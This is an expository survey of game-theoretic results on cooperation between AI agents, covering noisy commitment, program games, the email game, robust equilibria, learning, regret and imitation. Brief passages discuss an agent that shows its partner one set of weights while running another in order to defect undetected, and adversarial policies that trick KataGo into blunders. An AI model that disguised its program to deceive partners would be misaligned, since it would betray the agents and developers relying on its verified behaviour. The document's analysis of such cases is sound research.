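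It is less clear whether players would learn the mixed equilibrium. Oechssler and Schlag compared several models of learning with noisy observation. The equilibrium in which both players produce a moderate amount is strict, but its margin is only as large as the error rate. The set of starting points that lead to this equilibrium does not shrink to zero as the noise does. In one class of models, players adopt better strategies over time and occasionally experiment at random. If experiments are very rare and there are more than 100 players at an error rate of 1 per cent, the population spends nearly all its time at the moderate equilibrium. Only one model, in which players continuously adjust towards the best response, always favoured the leader.

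Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested a similar game on students in Berlin, with 20 leaders and 20 followers at each noise level. With 1 per cent noise, the number of leaders who chose the committed action rose from 13 in the first of five rounds to 19 in the last. With 10 per cent noise, it rose from 7 to 14. These results favour van Damme and Hurkens over Bagwell, though five rounds are too few to reveal a slow drift towards the other equilibrium. Without noise, 15 leaders chose the committed action in the first round and 14 in the last, which Huck and Müller attribute partly to boredom.

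A small cost of observation has an effect similar to noise. According to *The Fragility of Commitment*, if the follower must pay even slightly to see the leader's action, equilibrium payoffs in many standard games are the same as if the follower could not see it at all. This is because a follower who already knows what the leader will do has no reason to pay to look. The leader regains the advantage of committing first if players make errors as in a quantal response equilibrium, where worse mistakes are less likely, because the leader's action is then worth checking.

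### Why a committed program differs from a follower

If CliqueBot's test is noisy and both players always submit CliqueBot, every report of a different program is a mistake, yet CliqueBot still defects in response. By Bagwell's reasoning, a player should replace CliqueBot with a program that ignores the test.

A player who replaces CliqueBot with a program that always defects changes the text that the partner's program examines. With 10 per cent error, the partner's program cooperates 90 per cent of the time with a copy of itself but only 10 per cent of the time with any other program, so the replacement lowers the player's average payoff from 2.89 to 1.40. If the partner's behaviour stayed the same, always defecting would raise the player's payoff by 1 to 2 points.

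In Bagwell's game, the leader cannot see the follower's rule for responding to signals, so the follower can ignore a signal without affecting what the leader does. In the noisy program game, each player tests the other's rule, so a player has a reason to keep a rule that responds to its own test even when it already knows what the result should be.

This reason no longer applies if a player can alter the program after the test, or if the program tested is not the one that acts. An agent that shows its partner one set of weights and runs another is in the same position as Bagwell's follower. The test's error rates are then irrelevant, because the player can defect without changing the program being tested.

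### Recognising a rule of behaviour

Economists have also studied noisy recognition of strategies, though more with people in mind than programs. In *The Evolution of Cooperation Through Imitation* (Levine and Pesendorfer, 1999), players follow general rules of behaviour and receive a signal about each other's rule before they act. The signal might come from watching someone's earlier dealings, or from seeing a usually honest person blush when lying.

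Players in this model occasionally change their rule. They usually adopt the most successful rule already in use, sometimes copy another player at random, and much more rarely try a rule that nobody is using. Levine and Pesendorfer say that one rule beats another if it earns more whenever only those two rules are in use and it is the more common. They prove that a rule that beats all others prevails in the long run if the population is large enough.

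If players can recognise without error when others follow the same rule as they do, then in the long run players who reward their own kind and punish others, like CliqueBot, take over and cooperate fully. If recognition is poor enough, the population ends up at the ordinary equilibrium of the game. Between these extremes, the long-run outcome depends on how accurate the signals are, and in some cases it is worse than the ordinary equilibrium. According to the abstract of the published version, *The evolution of cooperation through imitation* (2007), more accurate information leads to more efficient outcomes.

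Their criterion is stricter than equilibrium. CliqueBot beats DefectBot if it earns more whenever it makes up more than half of a population containing only noisy CliqueBots and DefectBots. By the formula for p above, this requires 5b to be at most 2 − a − a², which allows error rates of up to about 32 per cent if both are equal. Between 32 and 37 per cent, mutual CliqueBot is still an equilibrium, but imitation would eventually favour DefectBot.

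Repeated play can greatly reduce the accuracy that cooperation requires. In *Codes of conduct, private information and repeated games*, Juan Block and David Levine study games in which players commit to codes of conduct, which describe how they will play and how their opponents should play. Players have some chance of recognising an opponent's code and also see private, noisy evidence of its actions. Block and Levine prove that a result like the folk theorem holds even when recognition is weak.

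Even unreliable recognition of another program's code can be enough to sustain cooperation in a repeated game, because simple strategies are often already close to equilibrium. In the 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who abandons grim trigger to defect in the last round raises its total only from 300 to 302. Suppose that each player's program tests the other's code before the first round and defects throughout if it detects a difference. A deviating player who is detected gets only 99 points, because it cooperates in the first round before seeing the other player defect. If the test never gives false alarms, a 1 per cent chance of detection is enough to deter this deviation, whereas deterring defection in a single-round game requires a 50 per cent chance.

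False alarms now do more damage because each one ruins all 100 rounds. If they occur independently 1 per cent of the time, two faithful programs average about 296 points each, and the test must catch a deviating program about 3 per cent of the time. A test can still be very weak and meet this requirement, but it must flag deviating programs more often than faithful ones. If it flags a disguised program exactly as often as a faithful one, a player can use the disguised program to defect in the last round without making detection any more likely, however many rounds come before it.

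With more than two players, some may have useful information about another player's code while others have none. Block and Levine's *A folk theorem with codes of conduct and communication* lets the players exchange public messages. It proves a folk theorem in which the players report their private information truthfully in equilibrium, so a player that cannot test another's code can rely on the reports of those that can.

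## How exact must agents' beliefs about each other be?

An agent that wants to cooperate often has to judge whether the other agent knows enough to cooperate and intends to. Slight doubts about what the other knows can rule out cooperation, even when both know that it would benefit them both. But beliefs about what the other will do can start far from the truth and still become accurate, as long as they don't exclude the truth.

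In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, but each can catch a hare alone. Cooperation is already an equilibrium of this game, so we can use it to study these problems separately from the temptation to defect.

| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Hare** | 2, 0 | 2, 2 |

The game has two strict equilibria, one where both players hunt stag and one where both hunt hare. A player should hunt stag only if it thinks the other will do so with probability at least 2/3, since at that probability the expected payoff from stag is 3 × 2/3 = 2, the same as from hare.

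### The electronic mail game

Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, showed that a long exchange of confirmations may not be enough for two players to coordinate. In a version with the payoffs above, stags are present half the time. When they are absent, hunting stag yields 0 and hunting hare still yields 2. Only Player One sees whether there are stags. If there are, One's computer sends a message to Two's computer, and each computer then automatically confirms every message it receives, including confirmations. Each message has a 1 per cent chance of being lost, which ends the exchange. Each player sees how many messages its own computer received.

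When stags are present, an average of 99 messages arrive. Yet neither player ever hunts stag in equilibrium:

1. If One sees no stags, it hunts hare.
2. If Two receives nothing, either there are no stags (probability 0.5) or the first message went astray (0.005). Two is therefore about 99 per cent sure that there are no stags, and hunts hare.
3. If One sees stags but gets no reply, either its message went astray (0.01) or Two's reply did (0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099). The first is slightly more likely, and in that case Two is hunting hare. Hunting stag pays One at most 3 × 0.4975, or about 1.49, so One hunts hare.
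4. If Two receives one message but no second, either its reply went astray or One's next message did. Again, it is slightly more likely that One got no reply and is hunting hare, so Two hunts hare.

The same step applies to every further message. A more reliable connection doesn't help, because when no reply comes, the chance that the last message was lost is above one half at any positive loss rate. Both players can hunt stag if no messages are ever lost, so cooperation again depends on an assumption holding exactly. According to *Faulty Communication*, the failure persists when messages are timed more realistically, and when more than two players meet in public but never all at once.

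The result depends on the payoffs. If a joint stag hunt were worth 5 points, a player would need to be only 40 per cent confident that the other would hunt stag before doing so itself. Player One could then hunt stag whenever it saw stags, and Player Two whenever it had received a message.

With the original payoffs, that plan is still an ε-equilibrium for a small ε. Only One can gain by deviating, and only when it gets no reply, which happens about 1 per cent of the time. It then gains about 0.51 points by hunting hare, or 0.005 averaged over all situations. But an agent that reconsiders after getting no reply will see that it can gain about half a point by switching to hare. If it switches and the other player expects this, step 4 follows and coordination unravels, much as cooperation does in a repeated game with a known last round.

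### Which kind of near-common knowledge is enough

Common knowledge requires infinitely many levels of knowing what others know, and the players in the mail game reach many of them but not all. Monderer and Samet (1989), in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, kept all the levels but relaxed the certainty required at each. Kajii and Morris (1997), in *Common p-Belief*, define an event as common p-belief if each player assigns it a probability of at least p, each assigns a probability of at least p to all the players doing so, and so on at every further level.

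An event is p-evident if every player gives it a probability of at least p whenever it occurs. If a p-evident event occurs only when there are stags, then the presence of stags is common p-belief whenever that event occurs. Nobody has to check infinitely many levels of beliefs about beliefs to establish this.

In the mail game, at least 20 messages can arrive without both players being confident that they did. When exactly 20 arrive, the player who sent the twentieth has heard nothing back and gives its arrival a probability of only 0.4975. The same problem arises with every other cut-off. So however many messages arrive, the presence of stags is never common p-belief for any p above 0.4975, but hunting stag requires a p of at least 2/3.

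Fewer messages can work better. If One sends a single message that needs no reply, One is 99 per cent sure that Two has received it, and Two learns from it that there are stags, so both can hunt stag whenever the message arrives. Automatic replies prevent this because One then treats silence as a sign that its message failed. Limiting the exchange to ten messages would also help, because all ten would arrive about 90 per cent of the time and the players could then hunt stag.

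*Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) shows that a mediator who informs both players directly has a similar effect. If each of the mediator's messages independently has a 99 per cent chance of arriving, a player who receives one is 99 per cent sure that the other has too. With the payoffs used here, the players can coordinate as long as no more than a third of the messages are lost.

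Any strict equilibrium survives under common p-belief if p is close enough to 1. By the margin bound from earlier, p = M/(m + M) is always high enough, where m is the margin and M is the payoff range. For hunting stag, this gives 3/4, slightly above the 2/3 actually required. *Proximity of Information in Games with Incomplete Information* extends the idea to games in which players already have private information. If two information structures are close in terms of common belief, each equilibrium under one is near an ε-equilibrium under the other. A less demanding measure of closeness would not guarantee this.

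### Equilibria that survive small doubts about the payoffs

A designer may be confident about agents' payoffs without knowing their beliefs about each other's beliefs. For such cases, Kajii and Morris (1997), in *The Robustness of Equilibria to Incomplete Information*, call an equilibrium of a game robust if every nearby game has an equilibrium with nearly the same behaviour. A nearby game has the same players and actions, and with high probability each player knows that its payoffs are those of the original game. The rest of the time, payoffs can be anything.

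Kajii and Morris's main condition uses p-dominance, which Shin, Rob and Morris (1995) introduced in *p-Dominance and Belief Potential*. An equilibrium is p-dominant if each player's action is a best response whenever that player assigns probability at least p to the others playing their parts. Each player can have a different p, and Kajii and Morris prove that an equilibrium is robust if these thresholds add up to less than 1.

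In the stag hunt, hare is the better choice when the other player hunts hare with probability at least 1/3. The two players' thresholds add up to 2/3, which is below 1, so mutual hare is robust. For mutual stag the thresholds add up to 4/3, and a small change to the mail game shows that mutual stag is not robust. Suppose stags are absent only 0.1 per cent of the time and 0.1 per cent of messages are lost. A player who receives no message then thinks it about as likely that there are no stags as that the message was lost, which is enough to restart the induction. As a result, the players never hunt stag, even though they face the stag hunt 99.9 per cent of the time.

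Such a chain of doubts cannot undermine the equilibrium in which both players hunt hare. Suppose each of two players is willing to hunt hare if they believe with probability at least p that the other will, where p is below 1/2. Kajii and Morris show that if the payoffs are as specified with probability 1 − ε, then this fact is common p-belief with probability at least 1 − ε(1 − p)/(1 − 2p). With p = 1/3, this bound is 1 − 2ε, so if the payoffs are as specified 99 per cent of the time, some equilibrium has both players hunting hare at least 98 per cent of the time, whatever else they know or suspect.

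This bound assumes a common prior, meaning that the players' beliefs differ only because they have observed different things. Kajii and Morris give an example without a common prior in which both players are almost certain of an event, yet it is never common p-belief, even for quite a small p. Agents from different developers could be in this position.

Almost every game with two players and two actions has exactly one robust equilibrium. In a symmetric game with two strict equilibria, it is the one that requires a confidence of less than one half. This criterion sometimes favours cooperation:

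- If players can submit only CliqueBot or DefectBot, and CliqueBot's test has a 10 per cent error rate, the required confidence was about 6 per cent. Mutual CliqueBot is therefore robust, and remains so up to error rates of about 32 per cent.
- If players in the endlessly repeated Prisoner's Dilemma can choose only grim trigger or constant defection, grim trigger requires a confidence of (1 − d)/(3d − 1), where d is the discount factor. This is about 6 per cent when d is 0.9 and reaches one half when d is 0.6. Between 0.5 and 0.6, mutual grim trigger is an equilibrium but not a robust one.

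In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, defection requires no confidence in the other player at all, so mutual defection is robust.

Some games have no robust equilibrium. Kajii and Morris describe one in which three players each choose heads, tails or a safe action worth 1/4. A player who doesn't play safe gets 1 for showing a different side from one particular opponent, −1 for showing the same side, and 0 if that opponent plays safe. The only equilibrium is for all three to play safe, and it is strict. But suppose there is a tiny chance that one player has payoffs that make it always show heads. A second player who thinks this has happened with probability 2/3 does better to show tails, a third who thinks with probability 2/3 that the second will show tails does better to show heads, and so on. With suitably arranged information, nobody ever plays safe. Each of these choices is better than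 any alternative by at least 1/12, so players who ignore smaller gains behave the same way.

These failures require long chains of linked suspicions. Every strict equilibrium is robust if there is a fixed limit on how many situations the players consider possible, or if their information about payoffs is independent. This is why capping the number of messages helps, and why independent trembles never break a strict equilibrium.

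### When no refinement is safe

Errors in measuring the payoffs can have the same effect as lost messages. Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme studied players who each see a slightly noisy measurement of the payoffs. Suppose that in the stag hunt, hunting stag together pays x instead of 3. A player who measures x below 2 hunts hare, whatever the other does. A player who measures just over 2 thinks there is about an even chance that the other's measurement is lower, so it hunts hare as well. The same reasoning applies to higher measurements up to x = 4, where an even chance of a partner is worth 2 points, the same as hunting hare. So when x is 3 and the noise is small, both players hunt hare, although both know that hunting stag together would pay more.

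In *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements*, Weinstein and Yildiz (2007) proved that small doubts can favour any rationalizable outcome, not only the less risky equilibrium. An action is rationalizable if it survives repeated elimination of actions that are not a best response to any belief about the other players' remaining actions. Stag and hare are both rationalizable. For any rationalizable action and any number k, Weinstein and Yildiz construct a player whose first k levels of belief are almost the same as in the original game, but for whom that action is the only rationalizable one.

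The mail game gives an example in each direction. In the version above, a player who has received many messages knows that it is in the stag hunt, knows that the other knows, and so on for many levels, but can only hunt hare. In a second version, the alternative to the stag hunt is a game with no hares, in which a single hunter can catch a stag for 3 points, and 60 per cent of messages are lost. Two hunts stag if it receives nothing, because it thinks there are probably no hares. If One gets no reply, it is 71 per cent sure that Two received nothing, which is enough for One to hunt stag too. The reasoning continues as before, so both players always hunt stag.

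Kajii and Morris would exclude this second example, because the players start with only a 50 per cent probability of being in the stag hunt. Weinstein and Yildiz defend their criterion for cases where there was no earlier stage with known probabilities. In those cases, an observer has only partial information about the players' current beliefs and cannot tell a player in the original game from one whose beliefs differ only at a very high level. On this view, a prediction is reliable only if it holds for every rationalizable strategy, and refinements such as trembling-hand perfection add no reliable predictions.

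Defection in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma passes this test because no other action is rationalizable. In the repeated game, the result neither guarantees cooperation nor rules it out. *Robust Predictions in Infinite-Horizon Games* (Weinstein and Yildiz, 2012) shows that if players are patient enough, a slight change in their beliefs can make almost any payoffs from the folk theorem the only rationalizable ones, including payoffs close to 3 each or close to 1 each. This holds even if it is common knowledge that the game repeats with a given discount factor and the players are uncertain only about the payoffs in each round.

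They also give an example with two rounds. Tit-for-tat is rationalizable in the twice-repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, so a slight change in beliefs can make it the only rationalizable plan. Two players with such beliefs cooperate in both rounds, although each thought this unlikely at the start. If its partner cooperates in the first round, a player revises its beliefs about the payoffs and then prefers to cooperate in the second.

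Penta (2013) argues that in many settings these tests are unnecessarily demanding. The tests drop every assumption of common knowledge about payoffs, so any action could turn out to be dominant. Someone who can rule out some of those possibilities, for example because both agents can verify part of the payoffs, may be able to make sharper predictions.

### Learning what the other player will do

Even players who agree completely about the payoffs may be unsure how others will act. In *Approximate Knowledge of Rationality and Correlated Equilibria*, Germano and Zuazo-Garin assume only that each player believes the others to be rational with probability at least p. Play then satisfies a constrained form of correlated equilibrium, in which players' actions can depend on related private signals. This limits how players can behave but does not determine a particular equilibrium, cooperative or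 not.

Players in a repeated game can learn to predict each other. In *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (1993), Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer consider players who know their own payoffs and start with a prior, meaning a probability for each strategy the others could be using. The players update these probabilities by Bayes' rule and always play a best response to their current beliefs. A prior contains a grain of truth if it gives positive probability to the strategies the others actually use. Kalai and Lehrer prove that if every player's prior contains a grain of truth, each player's predictions of future play become accurate with probability 1. For any positive ε, the players behave from some point on almost as they would in an ε-equilibrium of the repeated game.

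The grain of truth can be small. Suppose a player gives a probability of 1/1000 to its partner's true strategy, which never randomises. Whenever the partner makes a move that the player considered at most 50 per cent likely, Bayes' rule at least doubles the probability the player gives to the true strategy. This can happen at most nine times, because a tenth doubling would take the probability above 1.

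The theorem doesn't determine which equilibrium the players reach. Suppose d is 0.9 and each player thinks the other uses grim trigger with probability h and otherwise always defects. The best response is grim trigger if h is above about 6 per cent, and constant defection if it is lower. If h is 10 per cent for both players, both choose grim trigger and cooperate forever. If h is 5 per cent for both, both defect forever and never discover that they could have cooperated. In both cases, each player's prior gives positive probability to the other's actual strategy, and after one round each player predicts the other perfectly.

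### Why a rich prior may exclude the truth

An agent can try to ensure a grain of truth by giving some probability to a very wide range of strategies. John Nachbar showed in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (1997) that this can conflict with playing a best response.

In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Suppose the game is repeated, each player cares only about the current round, and each player's prior gives positive probability to every strategy in some large set of non-random strategies. If both players' strategies were in that set, each player would eventually predict the other's next move and choose the winning side. They can't both win, so at least one of them must be using a strategy that is missing from the other's prior.

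Adding the missing strategy to the set changes the best responses, and the problem can return. If the set contains every strategy that a computer program can carry out, the best response cannot be such a program. Otherwise, another program in the set could run it, see its next move and beat it every time. Nachbar found the conflict in a wide class of repeated games when players' beliefs are about equally rich. Small sets can avoid it, as in the example with grim trigger and constant defection, where every best response is already in the set. (No-regret learners, which don't try to model their opponents, avoid it too.)

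### A solution with reflective oracles

In *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016), Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein give agents access to a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle themselves. An agent can ask whether a program outputs 1 with a probability greater than some number p. The oracle answers correctly unless the probability is exactly p, in which case it may answer at random.

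The oracle's random answers prevent contradictions. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether it will output 1 with probability above one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. Either definite answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, and in that case the rules allow a random answer. Similarly, two players trying to outguess each other in matching pennies can both end up randomising evenly.

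Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein use this device to construct a set of strategies that contains every computable strategy and the best responses to a broad class of priors over the set itself. An agent can therefore have a very rich prior that doesn't exclude other agents reasoning in the same way.

A grain of truth may still not be enough if agents don't know how their environment works. An agent may believe that some untried action would be disastrous, and so never find out that it is harmless. The convergence theorem for unknown environments therefore assumes that agents learn by Thompson sampling. Each agent draws one hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, follows the best strategy for that hypothesis for a while, and then draws again. If all agents learn this way in a computable environment, then for any positive ε, the probability that each agent's strategy is within ε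 of a best response approaches 1.

This guarantees an approximate equilibrium but not cooperation, because constant defection is also an equilibrium of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Exploration can even make cooperation less likely. If a Thompson sampler tries defection once against grim trigger, its partner defects forever. Defecting is then the best response for the rest of the game, so the agent counts as having learned to play well. The theorem's benchmark is what the agent can still achieve, not what it could have earned by cooperating from the start.

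Cole Wyeth, Marcus Hutter, Leike and Taylor extended the result in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025). For repeated games with known rules, they prove that players who use best responses, without Thompson sampling, converge in Kalai and Lehrer's sense. Here too, the players reach some approximate equilibrium, which need not be cooperative. The strategies are limit-computable, meaning that a computer can approach them through a series of revised guesses but may never be able to tell that a guess is final.

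### Agents that predict their own actions

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans et al., 2025) treats an agent as part of the environment it tries to predict. The agent is uncertain about both its future actions and its future observations. If another agent runs a similar algorithm, the first agent's choice is evidence about what the other will choose.

Suppose an agent in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma believes its partner will make the same choice as it does with probability s, whichever choice that is. It expects 3s from cooperating and 5(1 − s) + s from defecting, so cooperation looks better when s is above 5/7, or about 0.71. At s = 0.8, the two figures are 2.4 and 1.8. The agent's belief need not be exact, but this kind of cooperation disappears if the agent thinks s is below 5/7.

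Mutual cooperation of this kind is still not a Nash equilibrium, so Meulemans and colleagues propose new equilibrium concepts for such agents. They also describe forms of cooperation that agents cannot reach if they treat their own actions as separate from the environment. Critics of this reasoning can reply that an agent's choice doesn't cause its partner's, however similar the two are. An agent that accepts this argument will defect even against an exact copy of itself.

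## Do learned agents come close enough to equilibrium for the theorems to apply?

Most AI agents get their strategies from training, which rarely produces an exact best response. How close it comes, and in what sense, depends on the method. Some algorithms guarantee that an agent does nearly as well as it would have with any single fixed action. Imitation makes an agent behave like the players it learned from, and gradient methods keep adjusting a strategy as long as a small change improves it. Only the guarantee about fixed actions leads directly to an approximate equilibrium, usually a weaker kind than a Nash equilibrium.

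### Regret

A player's regret over a series of rounds is how much more it would have earned by using the best single action in every round, with the other players' actions held fixed. A no-regret algorithm makes the average regret per round shrink to zero, whatever the other players do. One such algorithm, Hedge, gives more probability to actions that would have earned more so far. Over 10,000 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a well-tuned version keeps expected average regret below 0.03 points.

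Players who learn from the same history may act in correlated ways, which independent mixed strategies cannot describe. A coarse correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution over combinations of actions in which no player could gain on average by committing in advance to one action. In a correlated equilibrium, a player also cannot gain by switching after it learns the action drawn for it.

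*Learning (Coarse)-Correlated Equilibria in General-Sum Games* (Barakat, 2025) illustrates correlated and coarse correlated equilibria with a traffic light. A driver gets 0 for stopping, 1 for going while the other stops, and −5 if both go. The light signals one driver, chosen at random, to go and the other to stop. If the other driver obeys, a driver averages 0.5 by obeying, −2 by always going, and 0 by always stopping. Neither driver gains by disobeying after seeing the signal.

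If no player's average regret exceeds ε, the history of play is a coarse correlated equilibrium to within ε. This is because a player's average gain from switching to a fixed action in a randomly chosen round equals the player's average regret for not having played that action in every round.

But the players' average strategies, taken separately, may be far from equilibrium. Under the traffic light, each driver goes half the time. If they did this independently, each would average a payoff of −1 and could gain 1 by always stopping.

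Two-player zero-sum games are an exception, because low regret brings the players' average strategies close to equilibrium. Suppose that Row has averaged u points per round and that neither player's average regret exceeds ε. No fixed action would have earned Row more than u + ε per round, so Column's average strategy holds Row to at most u + ε. By the same argument, Row's average strategy guarantees Row at least u − ε. If both players use their average strategies, neither can gain more than 2ε by switching, so these strategies form a 2ε-equilibrium.

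The strategy a player uses in a particular round may still be easy to beat. Suppose two players of matching pennies cycle through heads–heads, heads–tails, tails–tails and tails–heads. Each wins half the time and would have done no better by always playing the same side, so neither has any regret, and their average strategies form the exact equilibrium. But an opponent who knew the cycle would win every round. The theorem's guarantee therefore doesn't apply if a developer deploys the last strategy from training instead of the average.

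### Low regret can mean defection

Suppose two no-regret learners play the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma over and over. Cooperating always earns a player at least 1 point less than defecting, so a player whose average regret is at most ε cooperates in at most a fraction ε of rounds. For the Hedge learners above, that is less than 3 per cent of rounds on average. Better learning lowers ε, which brings the players closer to mutual defection.

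This result depends on measuring regret as if the partner's actions were fixed. Two players who use grim trigger for 100 rounds cooperate throughout and earn 300 points each. Against the same record of cooperation, constant defection would have earned 500, so each player has an average regret of 2 points per round. Yet the best deviation against a partner that retaliates gains only 0.02 points per round. Low regret is therefore a poor goal for an agent whose partners respond to what it does.

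In some games, low regret does not even rule out dominated actions. Barakat notes that a coarse correlated equilibrium can consist entirely of strictly dominated strategies. This can happen because a player may have a better alternative to each action it takes, but no single action that would have done better over all the rounds. It cannot happen in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because defection does better than cooperation whatever the other player does.

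### A guarantee on total cost

For some games, low regret guarantees a reasonably good outcome for the whole group. Roughgarden (2015), in *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy*, studies the ratio between the total cost in the worst equilibrium and the lowest possible total cost. The ratio is at most 5/2 in his main example, a congestion game in which players choose routes and each road's cost to a user rises linearly with the number of users.

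A game with three players and six roads reaches this limit. A road with k users takes each of them k minutes, and each player can choose a route of two roads or a route of three. If everyone takes two roads, nobody shares a road and each journey takes 2 minutes. If everyone takes three, each player has one road to itself and shares each of the other two with one other player, so each journey takes 5 minutes. The routes can be arranged so that a player who alone switched to its two-road route would find three users on one road and two on the other, including itself. Its journey would still take 5 minutes, so everyone taking three roads is an equilibrium.

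Roughgarden's proof can include regret directly. Let C* be the lowest possible total cost, C the average total cost over the rounds played, and R the sum of the players' average regrets.

1. Each player's average cost is at most what it would have been on that player's route from the best outcome, plus the player's average regret.
2. Adding these up, C is at most R plus the sum of what the players would have paid if each had made that switch alone.
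3. If y players use a road in the best outcome and z use it now, a player who switches to it finds at most z + 1 users there. For whole numbers, y(z + 1) is never more than (5/3)y² + (1/3)z². Applying this to every road shows that the sum for the separate switches is at most (5/3)C* + (1/3)C.
4. Therefore C ≤ (5/3)C* + (1/3)C + R, which simplifies to C ≤ (5/2)C* + (3/2)R.

With zero regret, this is the 5/2 bound again. If the best total is 100 minutes and each of ten players has an average regret of 0.1 minutes, the bound rises only from 250 to 251.5 minutes. The extra term grows with the number of players, so a thousand players with the same average regret would add 150 minutes to the bound.

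The guarantee weakens gradually because the inequality in step 3 holds for every pattern of traffic, whether or not it is an equilibrium. Only step 1 of the proof, which compares each player's choices with a single fixed route, requires the players to be near-optimal. Roughgarden calls games that satisfy such an inequality smooth. *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (2011) extends the method to players who give some weight to other people's costs. Players can also reach low regret faster when all of them are learning. In *Optimistic Online Learning and Social Welfare of No-Regret Dynamics* (Barakat, 2025), algorithms that exploit gradual changes in the others' behaviour have better regret bounds than they would against an adversary.

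A smoothness bound cannot guarantee a higher total payoff than the worst equilibrium gives. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the equilibrium is mutual defection, which gives the players a total of 2 points out of a possible 6, so a smoothness bound cannot guarantee more than a third of the best total.

### Exploitability in games too large to search

Calculating regret or exploitability exactly requires checking every alternative strategy. This is easy in the Prisoner's Dilemma and feasible in small poker games, but not in Go, where a strategy is a plan for every possible position. Researchers instead train an opponent against the program and measure how much the opponent wins. Because a better opponent may exist, the result is only a lower bound on exploitability.

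KataGo, a Go program that plays far better than any human, shows how misleading such a measurement can be. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained opponents specifically to beat KataGo, and these won more than 97 per cent of games against it at superhuman settings. If each side is equally likely to play either colour, the equilibrium win rate is 50 per cent, so KataGo's exploitability was at least 47 percentage points out of a possible 50. Tests using only opponents that try to play Go well could have measured almost no exploitability.

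The adversaries did not play Go well but tricked KataGo into serious blunders. The same attack worked against other superhuman programs without further training, and human experts learned to carry it out unaided. Versions of KataGo trained against the attack still had the weakness. Even a defence that stopped every known attack would not show how much a new one could exploit the program.

Tests of cooperative agents have the same limitation. If testers search and find no deviation that gains more than 0.1 points, they have not shown that the agents are in a 0.1-equilibrium. To show that, they would need an exhaustive search or a proof, such as the argument that every program other than CliqueBot gets at most 1 point against CliqueBot.

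### Imitating an equilibrium

An agent might avoid searching for an equilibrium by copying players who are already in one. This is difficult because an equilibrium depends partly on how players would respond to deviations, which never happen in equilibrium.

Suppose an agent learns from recordings of two grim-trigger players who cooperate for all 100 rounds. Either grim trigger or unconditional cooperation could reproduce every recorded move. An opponent's best deviation gains 2 points in total against grim trigger, but 200 against unconditional cooperation. More recordings of the same kind would not help the agent choose between the two strategies.

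*Multi-Agent Imitation Learning* (Tang, Fang and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem for a mediator, such as a navigation app, that learns to make recommendations by imitating an expert. It compares two measures of success. The value gap is how much worse off an agent is when everyone follows the learner's recommendations than when everyone follows the expert's. The regret gap is how much more an agent can gain by disobeying the learner than by disobeying the expert.

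The regret gap can provably grow in proportion to the length of the game, even if the learner matches exactly how often the expert reaches each situation and what it recommends there. In one example, an agent that disobeys at the first step reaches a situation that the expert's recommendations never lead to. The learner has no data on what the expert would have recommended there, and a poor recommendation can make disobedience profitable at every later step.

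One remedy is to collect demonstrations that cover every situation. Let ε be the average imitation error, H the number of steps, and u the most that a single step can change an agent's total payoff when the expert guides the others. If every situation makes up at least a share β of the demonstrations, ordinary imitation has a regret gap at most on the order of εuH/β. But β can be tiny, because some situations may come up very rarely.

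Tang and colleagues give two algorithms that remove β from the bound. MALICE also needs demonstrations of every situation, but it gives more weight to the situations that deviations would lead to. BLADES queries the expert for its recommendation after each possible deviation. Both algorithms are idealised, and Tang and colleagues leave practical versions to future work.

The bounds also suggest that some cooperative strategies are easier to imitate than others. Under grim trigger, one defection affects every later round, so u grows with the length of the game. Under generous tit-for-tat, u stays small because play soon returns to cooperation. Demonstrators who occasionally make mistakes can be more useful than perfect ones, because recordings of their play include responses to a defection.

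### Learners that can read each other's parameters

In *Parametric Open Source Games*, Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026) study a version of the program game for agents that learn by gradient methods. Each player chooses a parameter between −5 and 5 and repeatedly adjusts it in whichever direction raises its own payoff. A player with parameter x whose partner has parameter y cooperates with probability 1/(1 + e^−(x + γy)), where the coupling γ measures how strongly a player's behaviour responds to its partner's parameter.

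When both parameters are 0, each player cooperates half the time. A small increase in one player's parameter raises its partner's probability of cooperating by γ times as much as its own. The player's own extra cooperation lowers its payoff at a rate of 1.5 points, while its partner's extra cooperation raises it at a rate of 3.5 points. Selfish learning therefore moves towards cooperation if 3.5γ is more than 1.5, which means γ is above 3/7, about 0.43. In simulations started near this midpoint, average cooperation passed one half at a coupling γ close to the predicted value.

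If both players currently cooperate with probability p, the threshold is (1 + p)/(4 − p), which rises from 0.25 near full defection to about 0.67 near full cooperation.

Todorov and colleagues test separately whether full cooperation is an equilibrium. At couplings of 0.7 and 1.5, they hold one player's parameter at 5 and check every value the other could choose. The remaining rows follow from the same formula.

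| Coupling | Selfish learning from the midpoint moves towards | Most a player can gain by leaving full cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Defection | 1.97 |
| 0.5 | Cooperation | 1.55 |
| 0.7 | Cooperation | 0.96 |
| 0.9 | Cooperation | 0.10 |
| 1 | Cooperation | 0 |
| 1.5 | Cooperation | 0 |

At a coupling of 0.7, a player that lowers its parameter from 5 to about −4.7 cooperates only 23 per cent of the time, while its partner still cooperates 85 per cent of the time. The player's payoff rises from 3 to 3.96. A gradient learner would not find this change, because near full cooperation any small reduction in its parameter lowers its payoff, but an agent that considered larger changes would find it.

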